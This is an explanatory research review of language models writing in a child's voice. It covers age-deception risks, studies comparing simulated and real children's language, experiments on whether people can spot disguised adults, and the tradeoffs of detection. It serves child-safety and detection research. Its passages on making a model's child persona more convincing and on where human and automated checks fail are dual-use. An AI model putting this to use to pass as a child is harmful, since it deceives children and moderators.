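# Language models writing as children: misuse, human judgement and detection

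## What it means for a text to pass as a child's

Child-voiced text is text whose wording and content lead a reader to think a child wrote it. The writer may be a child, an adult, or a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that someone has told to write as a child would.

Suppose a message from an unknown account arrives in an online game's chat. It has loose spelling and short sentences, mentions a maths test, and says the writer is twelve. The recipient, whether another twelve-year-old or a moderator who works for the game, has little but the text to go on when deciding whether to believe it. Such contact is common. Over half of the children asked about online gaming said they at least sometimes interact with people they have met only online, according to Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), a summary of research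 by the UK communications regulator.

Mistaking an adult for a child is harmful, and so is mistaking a child for an adult. An adult who passes for twelve gains trust that children do not usually give to adult strangers. A real twelve-year-old whom nobody believes may lose an account or get no answer when asking for help.

### How a language model writes as a child

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or an emoji. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how the model takes the tokens so far, w₁ … wₙ, and computes a probability for every possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). It then draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

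A writer's age affects this procedure only through the text that the model has to continue. If that text introduces a conversation between a six-year-old and her mother, the probable continuations resemble what six-year-olds say in the training data. The six-year-old is a persona, a character that someone tells a language model to write as.

A persona can be less capable than the model behind it. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*. ChatGPT's default persona answered a simple sum exactly, but when the model played a father without a calculator, it wrote as if he could not work out the answer. They then had two OpenAI models play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. As the stated age rose, the simulated children's language grew more complex and they correctly answered more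 questions about other people's beliefs. These trends alone do not show how closely the output matches real children's speech.

In 2014, programmers presented their chatbot as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and it persuaded a third of the judges at a contest that it was human. The boy's age and nationality gave the judges a reason to forgive bad grammar and gaps in general knowledge. Today's much stronger models still benefit from a persona. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that two models passed for human when their instructions gave them a humanlike persona, but did not do so reliably without one.

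Instructions are the easiest way to change how a model writes. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, takes more work but can be much more effective. *IMPersona* (2025) had 114 participants judge imitations of particular people. The best fine-tuned system, which also had a memory of facts about the person, passed 44% of the time, compared with 25% for the best system that relied on instructions alone. An experiment that only instructs a model to sound like a child may therefore underestimate how convincing a determined user could make it.

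### Three questions about one message

Someone who doubts the message from the twelve-year-old could be asking any of these:

- Did a machine write it?
- Did a child write it?
- Did the child it names write it?

People often confuse passing as human, passing as a member of a group and passing as a particular person, partly because the best-known test of machine writing is only about telling machines from people. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, recount that the imitation game Alan Turing proposed in 1950 started from a man who pretended, in written messages, to be a woman, while an interrogator tried to pick out the real woman. Turing then replaced the man with a machine. The interrogator had to recognise a member of a group, which is close to judging whether a child wrote something. In Wellyanto and colleagues' own version, the Personal Imitation Game, the interrogator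 knows a particular person and has to choose between that person and an impostor.

*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) distinguishes general human-likeness from fidelity to a particular person, and notes that a fictional persona can seem human without resembling any real person. Child-voiced text needs a standard between these two, because a message that sounds perfectly human could still be an adult's. Brunet also argues that being indistinguishable depends on the judge as well as the system, including how long and how deeply the judge can probe. A text that convinces a stranger who reads a few lines may therefore not convince a teacher who reads more.

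Each question has its own kind of check. An AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Age estimation infers a person's likely age from writing, behaviour or a face, without an identity document. Authorship verification tests whether a particular person wrote a disputed text by comparing it with that person's known writing, so it requires samples of that writing.

### Four cases

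The answers differ depending on who might have sent the message. The last column of the table lists the checks that should raise a flag if they worked perfectly.

| Case | Did a machine write it? | Did a child write it? | Did the named child write it? | Check that should flag it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child writes unaided | No | Yes | Yes, if the name is the child's own | None |
| A child uses a chatbot | Wholly or partly | Partly, or only as the sender | Partly, or only as the sender | AI-text detector |
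| An adult poses as a child by hand | No | No | No | Age estimation; authorship verification if the message names a real child |
| An adult poses as a child with a model | Yes | No | No | AI-text detector; age estimation; authorship verification if the message names a real child |

Real children do not always sound their age, so a child's unaided writing may fail a check that it should pass. In *Evaluating LLMs on Generating Age-Appropriate Child-Like Conversations* (Hassan, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025), Norwegian education professionals guessed ages from transcripts and judged a real nine-year-old to be about twelve.

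Many children use chatbots. The research network EU Kids Online (2026) surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 European countries, and 33% had used generative AI in the past month to write essays or stories for school. The share ranged from 14% in Finland to 48% in Belgium. Teachers sometimes require it. A 13-year-old in Spain told the network's interviewers that his class had to use ChatGPT to make an affectionate letter for their mothers or anyone else they chose. In the United States, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 35% of the 13- to 17-year-olds surveyed had used a chatbot to help edit something they wrote for school. Both surveys' figures are for schoolwork, and the share for private messages may well be lower. But AI use in general is widespread. A larger comparative study by EU Kids Online (2026), covering ages 10 to 16 in 19 countries,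 found that around two-thirds of children regularly use AI tools.

An edited essay is also hard to label as simply human or machine-written. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024), a survey of the field, treats text co-written by a human and a model as a separate problem, harder than telling human text from machine text. Authorship verification can also go wrong. If a chatbot has edited a girl's spelling and phrasing, her letter may no longer look like her other writing, although she meant every word and sent it herself.

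Adults posed as children in writing long before language models could do it for them. This is a form of age deception, which means leading someone to believe you are much younger or older than you are. Police also use decoys, which are officers, researchers or programs that pose as a child to find people who target children. *Former police officer caught sending indecent messages to undercover colleague*, published by Scotland's prosecution service (COPFS), describes one such operation. A serving police officer believed he was writing to a 12-year-old but was writing to an undercover colleague, and in March 2026 a court jailed him for 12 months. When an adult types every word, there is no AI-generated text for a detector to find.

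When an adult uses a model to write as a child, a detector of AI-generated text can flag the message, but it would also flag one from a child who asked a chatbot for help, so the flag doesn't show which of the two sent it. Age estimation from the text has the opposite problem. It can mistake the adult for a child, because the persona is meant to supply the cues it looks for.

Real cases may also not match any one row. According to *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations*, a police officer in Connecticut posed as a 14-year-old girl using software that makes a face look younger. A text detector could not detect this use of AI because it was in the photographs.

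The detection rate is the share of fakes that a check flags. A false positive is a genuine text or user that the check flags as fake. The base rate is the share of all cases checked that are fake. When the base rate is low, even a fairly accurate check can flag more genuine children than fakes.

All three depend on what "fake" means. Suppose an AI-text detector flags the letter that a chatbot polished for the girl. The flag is correct if the question was whether a machine wrote the letter, but it is a false positive if a moderator wanted to know whether a child was behind the account. A published accuracy figure therefore means little unless readers know which question the testers were asking.

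### Invented children, named children and open role-play

A reader who doubts that an invented child is real has no earlier writing to check and no school or parents to call. A language model can write as a child without having a settled biography for that child. Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to a player in a game of twenty questions who never picks an object and only gives answers consistent with the earlier ones. If asked to reveal the object twice, such a player may name two different objects. A model playing an invented twelve-year-old can likewise make up the name of a pet or a teacher when someone asks for it.

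When a text imitates a real, named child, there is much more to check, and the child whose identity is used is a second victim. Relatives know how the child writes and can ring to ask. Knowing the person seems to help people spot an imitation. Wellyanto and colleagues cite earlier work in which imitations built from ten years of a person's private messages failed with acquaintances and did far better with strangers. But in *IMPersona*, the imitation also fooled some participants who were close to the person, including family.

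Models have already imitated real children, with permission. For *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues built DoppelBot, a game in which middle schoolers each chat alongside an AI double that copies their name, interests and writing style. The players know the doubles are there and try to vote them out.

That knowledge separates the game from deception. A novelist who writes a chapter in a ten-year-old's voice deceives nobody, because readers know what a novel is. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a model plays a child aged 7 to 11 so that researchers can test how safely chatbots respond to children, and nobody takes that child for real either. Deception begins when a person presents the text to a reader who doesn't know the child is invented, and intends the reader to believe a child wrote it. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language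 model cannot deliberately deceive anyone, because it has no beliefs or intentions in the literal sense. The same software can serve either purpose, though. Schumacher and colleagues warn that an engine able to mimic adolescent speech could be used to deceive, and they withheld the information behind their personas.

### The case for detection

The argument for building tools that look for machine-written text in a child's voice rests on five premises, which the following sections test in turn:

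1. Language models can write text that readers accept as a child's.
2. The people who receive such text cannot reliably tell.
3. This adds harm that would not otherwise occur.
4. A workable check exists.
5. The check is worth its cost to real children.

The opening premise requires only that readers accept a text as a child's, which is easier to achieve than close resemblance to children's writing. *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025) found clear differences between models' and children's descriptions in vocabulary, sentence length and meaning, but people reading chat messages don't measure features such as sentence length. Testing whether recipients can tell the difference means measuring how often they are wrong, and under what conditions. The DoppelBot players voted correctly most of the time, but they knew that half the participants in the chat were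 machines, and recipients of ordinary messages get no such warning.

The harm a language model adds should be judged against what an adult could already do by posing as a child without one. A model might let the same person write to more children at once, write in a language they don't speak, or keep up the act for longer. If it makes no such difference in practice, there is no reason to detect machine text in particular. Age estimation would still be justified, because it targets the adult's age and would apply equally to an adult who types every word.

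A workable check has to handle the messages people actually send, which are often only a line or two long, and it has to answer its user's question. If the question is whether the writer is a child, even a perfect AI-text detector would miss an adult posing as a child who types by hand, and would flag a child who asked a chatbot for help. Mistakes can harm real children through false accusations and lost accounts. A service may also demand evidence such as a face scan or an identity document from a child who wants to correct the mistake.

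## How closely language models reproduce children's language

Linguists have measured children's speech and writing for decades, so researchers can compare a model's imitation of a child with real children's language. The results are only indirect evidence about the first premise, because a model's text could match children's averages on every measure and still contain one odd remark that shows a child didn't write it.

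### How children's language changes with age

Mean length of utterance is one of the most widely used measures. An utterance is a stretch of speech, often shorter than a sentence, and researchers usually count its length in morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning ("dogs" has two, "dog" and "-s"). According to norms that Milička and colleagues cite, the average is 1 to 2 morphemes at age one and 3.75 to 4.5 by age four. Children say single words at around age one, combine two words by age two, and produce short sentences at three and complex ones at four. After five they can tell a brief story.

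Length is a less useful guide in conversation. *Beyond Length* (2026) argues that evaluators should also look at how a child's turn fits the preceding question and what it adds, because a longer utterance isn't necessarily more developed.

Vocabulary changes too. The usual measure of its variety is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the dog" has three different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.6. The ratio falls as a text gets longer because words recur, so comparisons need samples of similar length. Young children also talk mostly about concrete things and tend to leave out small grammatical words such as "the" and "is".

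Real conversation is full of fragments, utterances without a predicate such as "my turn" or "the red one". It also contains errors. Liu and Fourtassi (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction*, list omitted words, mispronunciations and non-standard grammar among the habits of young children, and note that many such habits persist into adolescence.

Researchers can also measure how closely a reply follows the previous turn. A program converts each utterance into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that utterances with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

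cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between two utterances' vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the utterances are unrelated. Turn-by-turn alignment is the average similarity between neighbouring turns. Repetition raises it, and ignored questions and sudden changes of subject lower it.

### Simulated children under seven

In Milička and colleagues' simulated conversations, GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 wrote the child's lines, while the parent's lines followed a script. The researchers counted the letters in the child's replies and measured how far a compression program could shrink them, since simple, repetitive text compresses well. Most of the increase in complexity came between ages one and two, and both measures then levelled off, although real children are only beginning to combine words at two.

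The script included a standard test of whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. A puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child is then asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. Three-year-olds often get this wrong, and most children get it right from about four. One simulated one-year-old answered "Cup-cup! Choco!", which sounds like a baby repeating syllables but is also the right answer. GPT-4 imitated a young child's speech but not a young child's limited understanding, since it gave a high proportion of correct answers to this question even as a one-year-old.

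Liu and Fourtassi compared models with 40 recorded conversations from CHILDES, a public archive of talk between children and adults, using ten for each age from two to five. They first had GPT-4o and Llama 3, a smaller model from Meta, produce single replies. As the stated age rose, the simulated children's words became less concrete and their utterances longer and more complex, as in real children. GPT-4o was close to the real children on most of the six measures.

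The researchers then had one copy of a model play the child and another the parent for a whole conversation. The child's utterances became considerably longer and more complex, and they followed the parent's words more closely than real children's do. Showing the model a few real exchanges first brought only minor to moderate improvement. The utterances stayed too long even when the instructions limited their length.

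This drift matters for deception because winning someone's trust usually takes more than one message. But both speakers in the experiment were language models, and each may have made the other's turns longer and tidier. A person who sends short, abrupt messages might not have the same effect.

### Invented conversations and recorded ones

Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, made the most detailed comparison of this kind. They analysed 19,000 conversations, with about 280,000 utterances, from TinyDialogues, a collection that GPT-4 wrote for children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. They compared these with recordings of toddlers, of children over three, of school classrooms and of adults talking to each other. To make the comparison fair, they cut the recordings into pieces about as long as the GPT-4 conversations and aimed for about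 940,000 words in each set, though the classroom recordings fell short.

GPT-4 reproduced children's word use well. Its vocabulary became more varied as the stated age rose, and came close to the variety of real talk. Its words also became less concrete with age, as real children's do, but they were slightly too concrete at every age. GPT-4 reproduced children's sentences less well. The table compares the dialogues for five-year-olds with the recordings of children over three.

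| Measure | Recorded conversations | GPT-4's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | 39.3% of utterances | 5.0% |
| Complex utterances, with at least two predicates | 14.4% | 66.2% |
| Commands | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Questions | 15.2% | 18.2% |
| Average turns per dialogue | 45.3 | 13.7 |
| Turn-by-turn alignment | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Similarity of the speakers over the whole dialogue | 0.74 | 0.72 |

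In the recordings, about four in ten utterances were fragments and one in seven was complex. In the dialogues GPT-4 invented, one in twenty was a fragment and two thirds were complex. The recordings contained 216,924 utterances, averaging roughly 4 words each, while the invented dialogues contained 69,215, averaging roughly 14.

The last two rows of the table measure similarity over a whole conversation and from one turn to the next. GPT-4's parent and child stayed on a shared topic overall about as much as real ones did, but each reply followed the previous turn far more closely. Real parents and children keep talking about the same toy or meal, though they leave the topic and return to it along the way. In GPT-4's conversations, almost everyone answers what the other person has just said.

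The percentages for fragments and complex utterances cover everyone in the conversation, including parents, so they do not show how the child alone spoke. However, Bunzeck and Padovani separated the speakers when they measured utterance length. From age five, the simulated children's utterances were longer than those of any group in the recordings, including the adults.

The simulated two-year-olds spoke in shorter utterances than real toddlers, while their simulated parents spoke at excessive length. In the dialogues for 15-year-olds, the oldest age simulated, 83.1% of utterances were complex and 1.2% were fragments. A program that labels grammatical errors found few in the older simulated children's speech, but it was trained on recordings of much younger children, so it may label teenagers' sentences inaccurately.

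Adults in the recordings spoke in fragments 38.1% of the time, about as often as people in the recordings of children over three. Much of what GPT-4 failed to reproduce, such as interruptions and half-finished thoughts, is therefore typical of speech in general rather than of children. Bunzeck and Padovani suggest that the model drifts towards the complete sentences of written text as the simulated child gets older. This may be less of a handicap in typed messages than these figures suggest, because people do not expect typing to look like a transcript.

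The purpose of the collection also matters. Its makers wanted dialogues for training other models, so they asked GPT-4 for ones that contained particular words and suited a particular age. Someone who wanted to imitate a child realistically would write a different prompt and might get more realistic language. In a pilot test by Bunzeck and Padovani, a small model came much closer to the natural mix of fragments and complex utterances after further training on real dialogue.

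### Schoolchildren's writing

Older children's writing is a fairer comparison for a typed message. Hanna Woloszyn and Benjamin Gagl, in *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?*, used 1,922 texts by 251 German primary school pupils, aged 9.6 on average. The pupils looked at one of eight picture stories about a boy, a girl and a dog, discussed it with each other for ten minutes, and wrote about it for half an hour. Woloszyn and Gagl had OpenAI's models write the same number of texts about the same pictures. They told GPT-4V only the pupils' average age. For each text by GPT-4o, they also included two of the children's texts about other stories in the prompt.

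| Measure | Children | GPT-4V, age only | GPT-4o, with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words and punctuation marks per text | 111 | 189 | 83 |
| Different words in all texts | 6,364 | 3,855 | 2,354 |
| Lexical richness (log type-token ratio) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Median sentence length | 10 | 16 | 11 |

The children's writing scored higher than either model's on lexical richness. This measure divides the logarithm of the number of different words by the logarithm of the total number of words, which reduces the effect of text length. Nouns made up 30% of the children's words and 24% of GPT-4o's, and a higher share of nouns is associated with more specific descriptions. With two examples, the typical model-written sentence fell from 16 words to 11, compared with 10 for the children. The children's sentences still varied more in length, with some much shorter and others much longer.

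Woloszyn and Gagl also tested whether words were related to each other in the same way in the children's and the models' texts. In each set of texts, they measured how similar every pair of shared words was, based on the words that appeared around them, and then correlated the results between sets. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same pairs were similar or dissimilar in both sets. The correlation with the children's texts was 0.1 for GPT-4V and 0.2 for GPT-4o. Both correlations are low, but it is hard to say how low without knowing how well two halves of the children's own texts would correlate.

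Some of the differences come from the set-up. The children knew the characters' names and had just talked the story through. The models were told to describe a picture, and GPT-4o used the word for "girl" 1,240 times to the children's 106. The models' narrow vocabulary is also apparent only across the whole collection. The children's texts came from 251 people, while a single model described each story about 240 times and tended to repeat itself from one text to the next.

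The comparison also leaves out spelling errors, the most obvious feature of a nine-year-old's writing. The children's spelling was corrected before the analysis, so the study cannot show whether a model misspells words the way a child does. Their punctuation was left unchanged, and some children used so little that the longest "sentence" was 278 words and punctuation marks long.

*SWIM* (Do, Kontak and Sachan, 2026) fills part of that gap by testing models from 2026. It used essays by American pupils in grades 7, 8 and 10 (roughly ages 12 to 16). The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 a real pupil's marks for content, organisation, word choice and other traits, and asked for an essay that deserved the same marks. An automatic scorer then graded the essays. The researchers measured how closely its marks agreed with the requested ones on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and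 0 is no better than chance, with large misses counting more than small ones.

Under every set of instructions, Claude and GPT-5.4 were better at controlling the content of a weak pupil's writing than its form, which includes sentence fluency, spelling and grammar. With its best instructions for this purpose, Claude reached 0.695 on content traits and 0.458 on form traits. GPT-5.4 was weaker overall.

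Do and colleagues found that Claude exaggerated pupils' mistakes when it wrote essays meant to deserve low marks. Its essays had 6.31 spelling errors per 100 words, compared with 4.22 in real weak essays, and 12.57 wrongly used capital letters, compared with 0.65. Its sentences were short and too simple, averaging 1.52 clauses where the pupils' averaged 3.15. Pupils who struggle with writing often run one clause into the next, perhaps for the same reason that some of the German children wrote endless sentences.

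GPT-4 did the opposite in the invented conversations, where its sentences were too complex and it made too few errors. Small models that Do and colleagues trained further on real essays produced more realistic sentence structure but hardly any grammatical errors. How a model's writing differs from children's therefore depends on the model and the task, and no single feature is enough to detect them all.

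Do and colleagues, however, asked for weaker and stronger essays by pupils of a similar age. This is a different task from imitating pupils of different ages, because a weak essay does not necessarily read like a younger child's.

### Whether a simulated child also reasons at its age

A writer's knowledge and reasoning are also clues to age, and they are harder for models to control than style. In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built ten tasks modelled on a standard intelligence test for children, covering vocabulary, memory, visual puzzles and speed. They told GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four other models to act as a child of 7, 10, 13 or 16 and had them complete the tasks in a web browser.

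None of the six models' scores rose steadily with the stated age, as they would have if the models had adjusted their abilities to it. GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 out of 1 when playing a seven-year-old, 0.49 and 0.46 at the two ages in between, and 0.52 when playing a 16-year-old. It did better on vocabulary at 7 than at 16. The researchers did not repeat the runs to see how much scores vary by chance, so small differences mean little.

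The simulated seven-year-old's profile of scores was also unlike any real child's. On this type of test, the average for each age is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. GPT-5.4 recalled every sequence of digits and letters perfectly, equivalent to a memory score of 180, or 5.33 standard deviations above the average for seven-year-olds. Its visual reasoning score was 70, 2 standard deviations below average. The low scores are partly due to the models' trouble with visual puzzles and timed browser tasks, so they are weak evidence of how the models play children.

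When Shen and colleagues added explicit limits on vocabulary, memory and reasoning for each age group, GPT-5.4's total rose steadily from 0.41 for the youngest group to 0.50 for the oldest. Its answers also used more complex language for older groups. Its memory for digits stayed perfect at every age, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell for the younger groups. Shen and colleagues conclude that current models mostly imitate the surface of childlike behaviour.

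In a game chat, a language model posing as a child can reveal that it knows too much without being given a memory test, for example when the talk turns to homework. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils that teachers use for practice. Each pupil has a profile that lists what a first, third or fifth grader knows and gets wrong. In 130 conversations where people had already marked at least one departure from the profile, the most common departure was knowing too much. It accounted for 66.9% of departures in the third-grade subtraction lessons, where the pupil was supposed to make a particular mistake.

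The researchers then recreated moments when a pupil had shown too much knowledge. Given only the teacher's subtraction question, GPT-5.3-chat broke the pupil's profile again 61.7% of the time. With the preceding conversation included, it did so 70% to 90% of the time, depending on how they presented the conversation. For a fifth-grade science lesson, the rate rose from 21.6% to between 33.3% and 47.1%. More capable models generally slipped less often. Making GPT-5.5 reason for longer did not reduce its slips, and slightly increased them when the conversation was included.

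These rates come from moments chosen because a model had already failed there, so they are much higher than the rate in ordinary use. The test is also stricter than any a reader could apply. Xu and colleagues had a written profile to check against, but someone chatting with an unknown nine-year-old doesn't know whether that child can subtract, and a bright child may give the same answer as a badly simulated one.

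However, both their results and Liu and Fourtassi's show that a simulated child looks better in a test with single questions than in a conversation. Single-question tests are still common. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) notes that most research assumes, without checking, that a simulation stays equally good from turn to turn. It also describes earlier interviews with teachers who had tutored simulated students and complained that the simulated students all used overly complex language and showed little emotional responsiveness.

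### Teenagers' chat and the single message

Almost all of this evidence concerns small children's speech or pupils' schoolwork, but the messages that matter most for age deception are typed, informal and supposedly from someone aged about 10 to 16. Bunzeck and Padovani had no recordings of private talk for that age group, and they compared GPT-4's imitations of 15-year-olds with adults' language.

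DoppelBot, the game in which pupils play against AI doubles of themselves, is the closest thing to a test on teenagers' chat. Schumacher and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. After the pupils filled in a worksheet about their interests and slang, the doubles' messages became more similar to the pupils' own in meaning and wording. The messages still differed in length, in how certain they sounded and in their use of informal markers. Yet one pupil was alarmed when a double started saying "no cap", slang for "no lie", because the players had used other slang but had never taught it that phrase.

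Slang is hard to test because it changes quickly. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) compared GPT-4o's slang with slang from dictionaries and found notable differences in how the words were formed. Dictionaries lag behind what teenagers type, and the comparison covered only English.

Another limit is that the studies that measured children's language most closely used GPT-4, GPT-4o or their contemporaries, which are now several generations old. The tests on 2026 models, which looked at essays and reasoning, suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. Nobody has repeated Bunzeck and Padovani's comparison using a current model instructed to write like a real child in a chat.

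A reader may miss even a large statistical difference, because it takes many utterances to notice an average. For five-year-olds, the probability that an utterance is not a fragment is 0.61 in real talk and 0.95 in GPT-4's version, so one such utterance is very weak evidence of who wrote it. If each utterance is independent of the others, the probability of ten in a row without a fragment is 0.61¹⁰, or less than 1%, in real talk and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, in GPT-4's. A detector that uses such statistics could pick up the difference with enough text, but two lines in a game chat are too few for a person, who would also need to know how often real children speak in fragments.

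## How well people can tell

People judge whether a message is really from a twelve-year-old by impressions, such as that a remark sounds too old or that the writer dodged a question. If the second premise is right, these impressions are unreliable.

Judging how old a writer is and judging whether a machine wrote the text are separate skills. Most experiments test only one, and few use text that a machine wrote in a child's voice.

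A reader who calls every writer a fake catches every fake but also wrongly accuses every real child, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. An accuracy figure also means little without the score expected from guessing.

### Pupils who chatted with disguised adults

The best-known experiment with children took place in 2010, long before chatbots could write convincingly. It was part of Isis, a Lancaster University project to develop software that would help police find adults posing as children online. About 350 pupils took part at a school in Cumbria, in the north of England.

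Ost describes the set-up in *Balancing Autonomy Rights and Protection*. The researchers told the pupils, from year 7 to year 13 (ages 11 to 18), only that the activity was about how people chat online. Each pupil chatted for fifteen minutes with someone at a computer in another room, who might be a child or an adult. The conversation started from a problem the other person supposedly had, such as finding time to revise for exams alongside a part-time job. The pupils then did the same with a second person. After both chats, the researchers asked the pupils who they thought they had been talking to.

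When pupils chatted with an adult posing as a child, they realised it 18% of the time. In Ost's account, this figure covers only the chats with adults, so it does not measure how often pupils mistook a real child for an adult. A newspaper report, *'Anti-grooming' software can detect paedophiles* (Garner, 2010), instead presented it as the share of pupils who could tell whether they were talking to an adult or a child.

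Tossing a coin would have caught half of the adults. The pupils caught only 18%, which means they mostly assumed they were talking to someone their own age. That was reasonable on a school computer during a lesson, but it is riskier in a public chat room. The experiment can't show how often pupils would assume it there.

Older pupils, including 17-year-olds, also did badly. Girls recognised the adults 22% of the time and boys 16%, according to The Engineer's *Language analysis tool to ascertain age and gender*. Awais Rashid, who led the research, said that the pupils' strategies misled them. The pupils relied on the subject of the conversation, slang, and whether the person claimed to be an adult or a child, all of which an adult can easily fake. The project's software, which analysed patterns of language use, scored far higher.

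*Safeguarding cyborg childhoods* (May-Chahal, Mason and colleagues, 2014) reports the research on how the children made these judgements, and May-Chahal's *Can you spot a stranger on the net?* summarises it for teachers. The research covered two schools, and the disguised adults were teachers playing a child with a particular problem. Pupils made 743 guesses at a stranger's age and 16% were correct, rising from 10% in year 7 to 22% by year 11.

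The 16% and the 18% measure different things. For the 16%, pupils had to give an age, which is harder than choosing between adult and child, and some of the strangers really were pupils. Only 10% of 260 guesses about gender were correct, although random guessing would get about half right. Either the role-play steered pupils towards the wrong answer, or the researchers counted something stricter than a choice between male and female.

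Many pupils said they trusted a stranger because the stranger's worries resembled their own. One year 7 pupil believed a stranger who felt unlike the people on magazine covers, because the pupil sometimes felt the same. Others reasoned that the stranger needed lifts and so was too young to drive, or made the spelling mistakes of a 14-year-old. In each case, the pupil compared the message with a general idea of what people that age are like, and the teachers had used the same idea to build their characters.

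Pupils who suspected an adult usually pointed to manner rather than content. A year 13 pupil noticed that the stranger wrote almost entirely in text-speak, whereas real teenagers mix it with ordinary language, and found it "a bit too practised". A year 10 pupil thought the strangers were "too chummy and weird". Language models can exaggerate too, as Claude did when it put more spelling errors into weak pupils' essays than real pupils make. A reader who knows how teenagers write might notice this, but few of the pupils in the experiment noticed the adults' exaggeration.

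### Adults are no harder to convince

In *I'm 13. I'm online. U believe me?*, Drouin, Egan and colleagues (2018) tested whether adults can tell when another adult is posing as a child. They recruited 262 adults from an American university and from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each chatted privately with one of 16 undergraduates, aged 19 to 38, who played a 13-year-old called Amber or James. The undergraduates were given a short biography to follow and told to chat like a teenager, but had no police training.

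When the undergraduates stated an age and gender, 83% to 88% of the participants believed the age. On average, participants put their chat partner at 13 or 14 in every version of the experiment except the one where the undergraduate gave no age, gender or school grade. Participants therefore seem to have relied heavily on what the undergraduates said about themselves. Style also contributed, since undergraduates who used more analytical language came across as older. As a group, the undergraduates used fewer long words and less analytical language than the adults they were chatting with.

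Drouin and colleagues were interested in decoys because defendants in police stings sometimes say they never believed they were talking to a child. Their result also bears on language models because it shows how little skill the deception takes. If an untrained student can convince more than four in five adults by stating an age and writing casually, a model doesn't need to reproduce the finer statistics of children's language to do the same. A model also has little room to do better than a human impostor in a single short chat, so any advantage would have to come from something else, such as letting one person run more chats.

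### Guessing the age of a simulated child

Neither of these experiments used machine-written text, but the Norwegian study by Hassan and colleagues did. In that study, education professionals, mostly teachers and educational psychology counsellors, judged ages from transcripts. Most had at least ten years' experience with children. They read 12 texts without knowing which were real. Two were interviews with children about everyday things such as favourite food and toys. Five language models wrote the rest, each answering the same questions once as a five-year-old and once as a nine-year-old. The table gives the average age guessed for each text.

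| Source of the text | Guess for the five-year-old | Guess for the older child |
|---|---|---|
| Real child | 5.00 | 12.05 |
| GPT-4 | 5.65 | 10.45 |
| NorBloom-7b | 5.85 | 8.40 |
| NorMistral-7b | 3.85 | 8.55 |
| GPTSW | 5.90 | 11.70 |
| RUTER-LLAMA-2-13b | 5.75 | 13.90 |

The professionals' average age estimate was exactly right for the real five-year-old and less accurate for every simulated one. They were about three years off for the real nine-year-old, and they agreed with one another more closely about this text than about any other. Their estimates were closer to nine for four of the five machine-written texts for that age than for the real child's text.

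Across all the texts, the professionals' age guesses were off by an average of 1.93 years for real children and 1.95 for simulated ones, a difference well within chance. The form asked for the age of the child in the text, so they had every reason to suppose that there was a child, and they were not asked whether a child had written it. The similar errors are therefore weak evidence for Hassan and colleagues' view that some models achieve similar perceived authenticity to real children's language, since a reader could guess "nine" and still, if asked, say that no nine-year-old wrote the text.

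The comparison also rests on one real interview per age group. If that child was unusually articulate, the 12.05 reflects the child rather than the professionals' judgement. The paper gives the child's age as ten when describing how the interviews were chosen, but as nine in the results. If the child was ten, the professionals were two years out instead of three, and three of the machine texts did better than the real one instead of four. The abstract gives the number of professionals as eleven, but the rest of the paper gives it as ten, which fits the statistics. They all read the texts in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the later guesses.

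A more reliable result is that the professionals did much worse with the older age group. Their average error was 1.20 years on the texts for age five and 2.69 years on those for age nine. Children's language changes fast in the early years and then varies more from child to child, so age is harder to judge in middle childhood. Strangers who pose as children online usually claim to be older than nine, and nothing in the study suggests that readers judge those ages any better. None of the texts came from an adult pretending to be a child, so the study also didn't test the judgement that matters most for age deception.

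*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025) reports a test of a simulated pupil built for a tutoring program to practise on. Experts saw three replies to the same tutor and chose the one that seemed most like a real pupil's thinking. One reply came from a real pupil on a question-and-answer platform, one from the new simulation and one from an older simulation. The experts chose the real pupil 42.1% of the time and the new simulation 41.7%, which leaves about 16% for the older one. They could therefore recognise the older simulation as an imitation, but could not tell the new one from a real pupil.

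Those were single replies. Simulations are less convincing over longer contact, as the measurements of drift over a conversation would suggest. In *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026), 15 trainee teachers in the United States each held five sessions of 10 to 15 minutes with "Josh", a simulated fifth-grader working on fractions. They complained that he sometimes talked too much and was too smart. However, they knew from the start that Josh was a program, and might have accepted the same behaviour from a real child.

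### Judging whether a machine wrote a pupil's text

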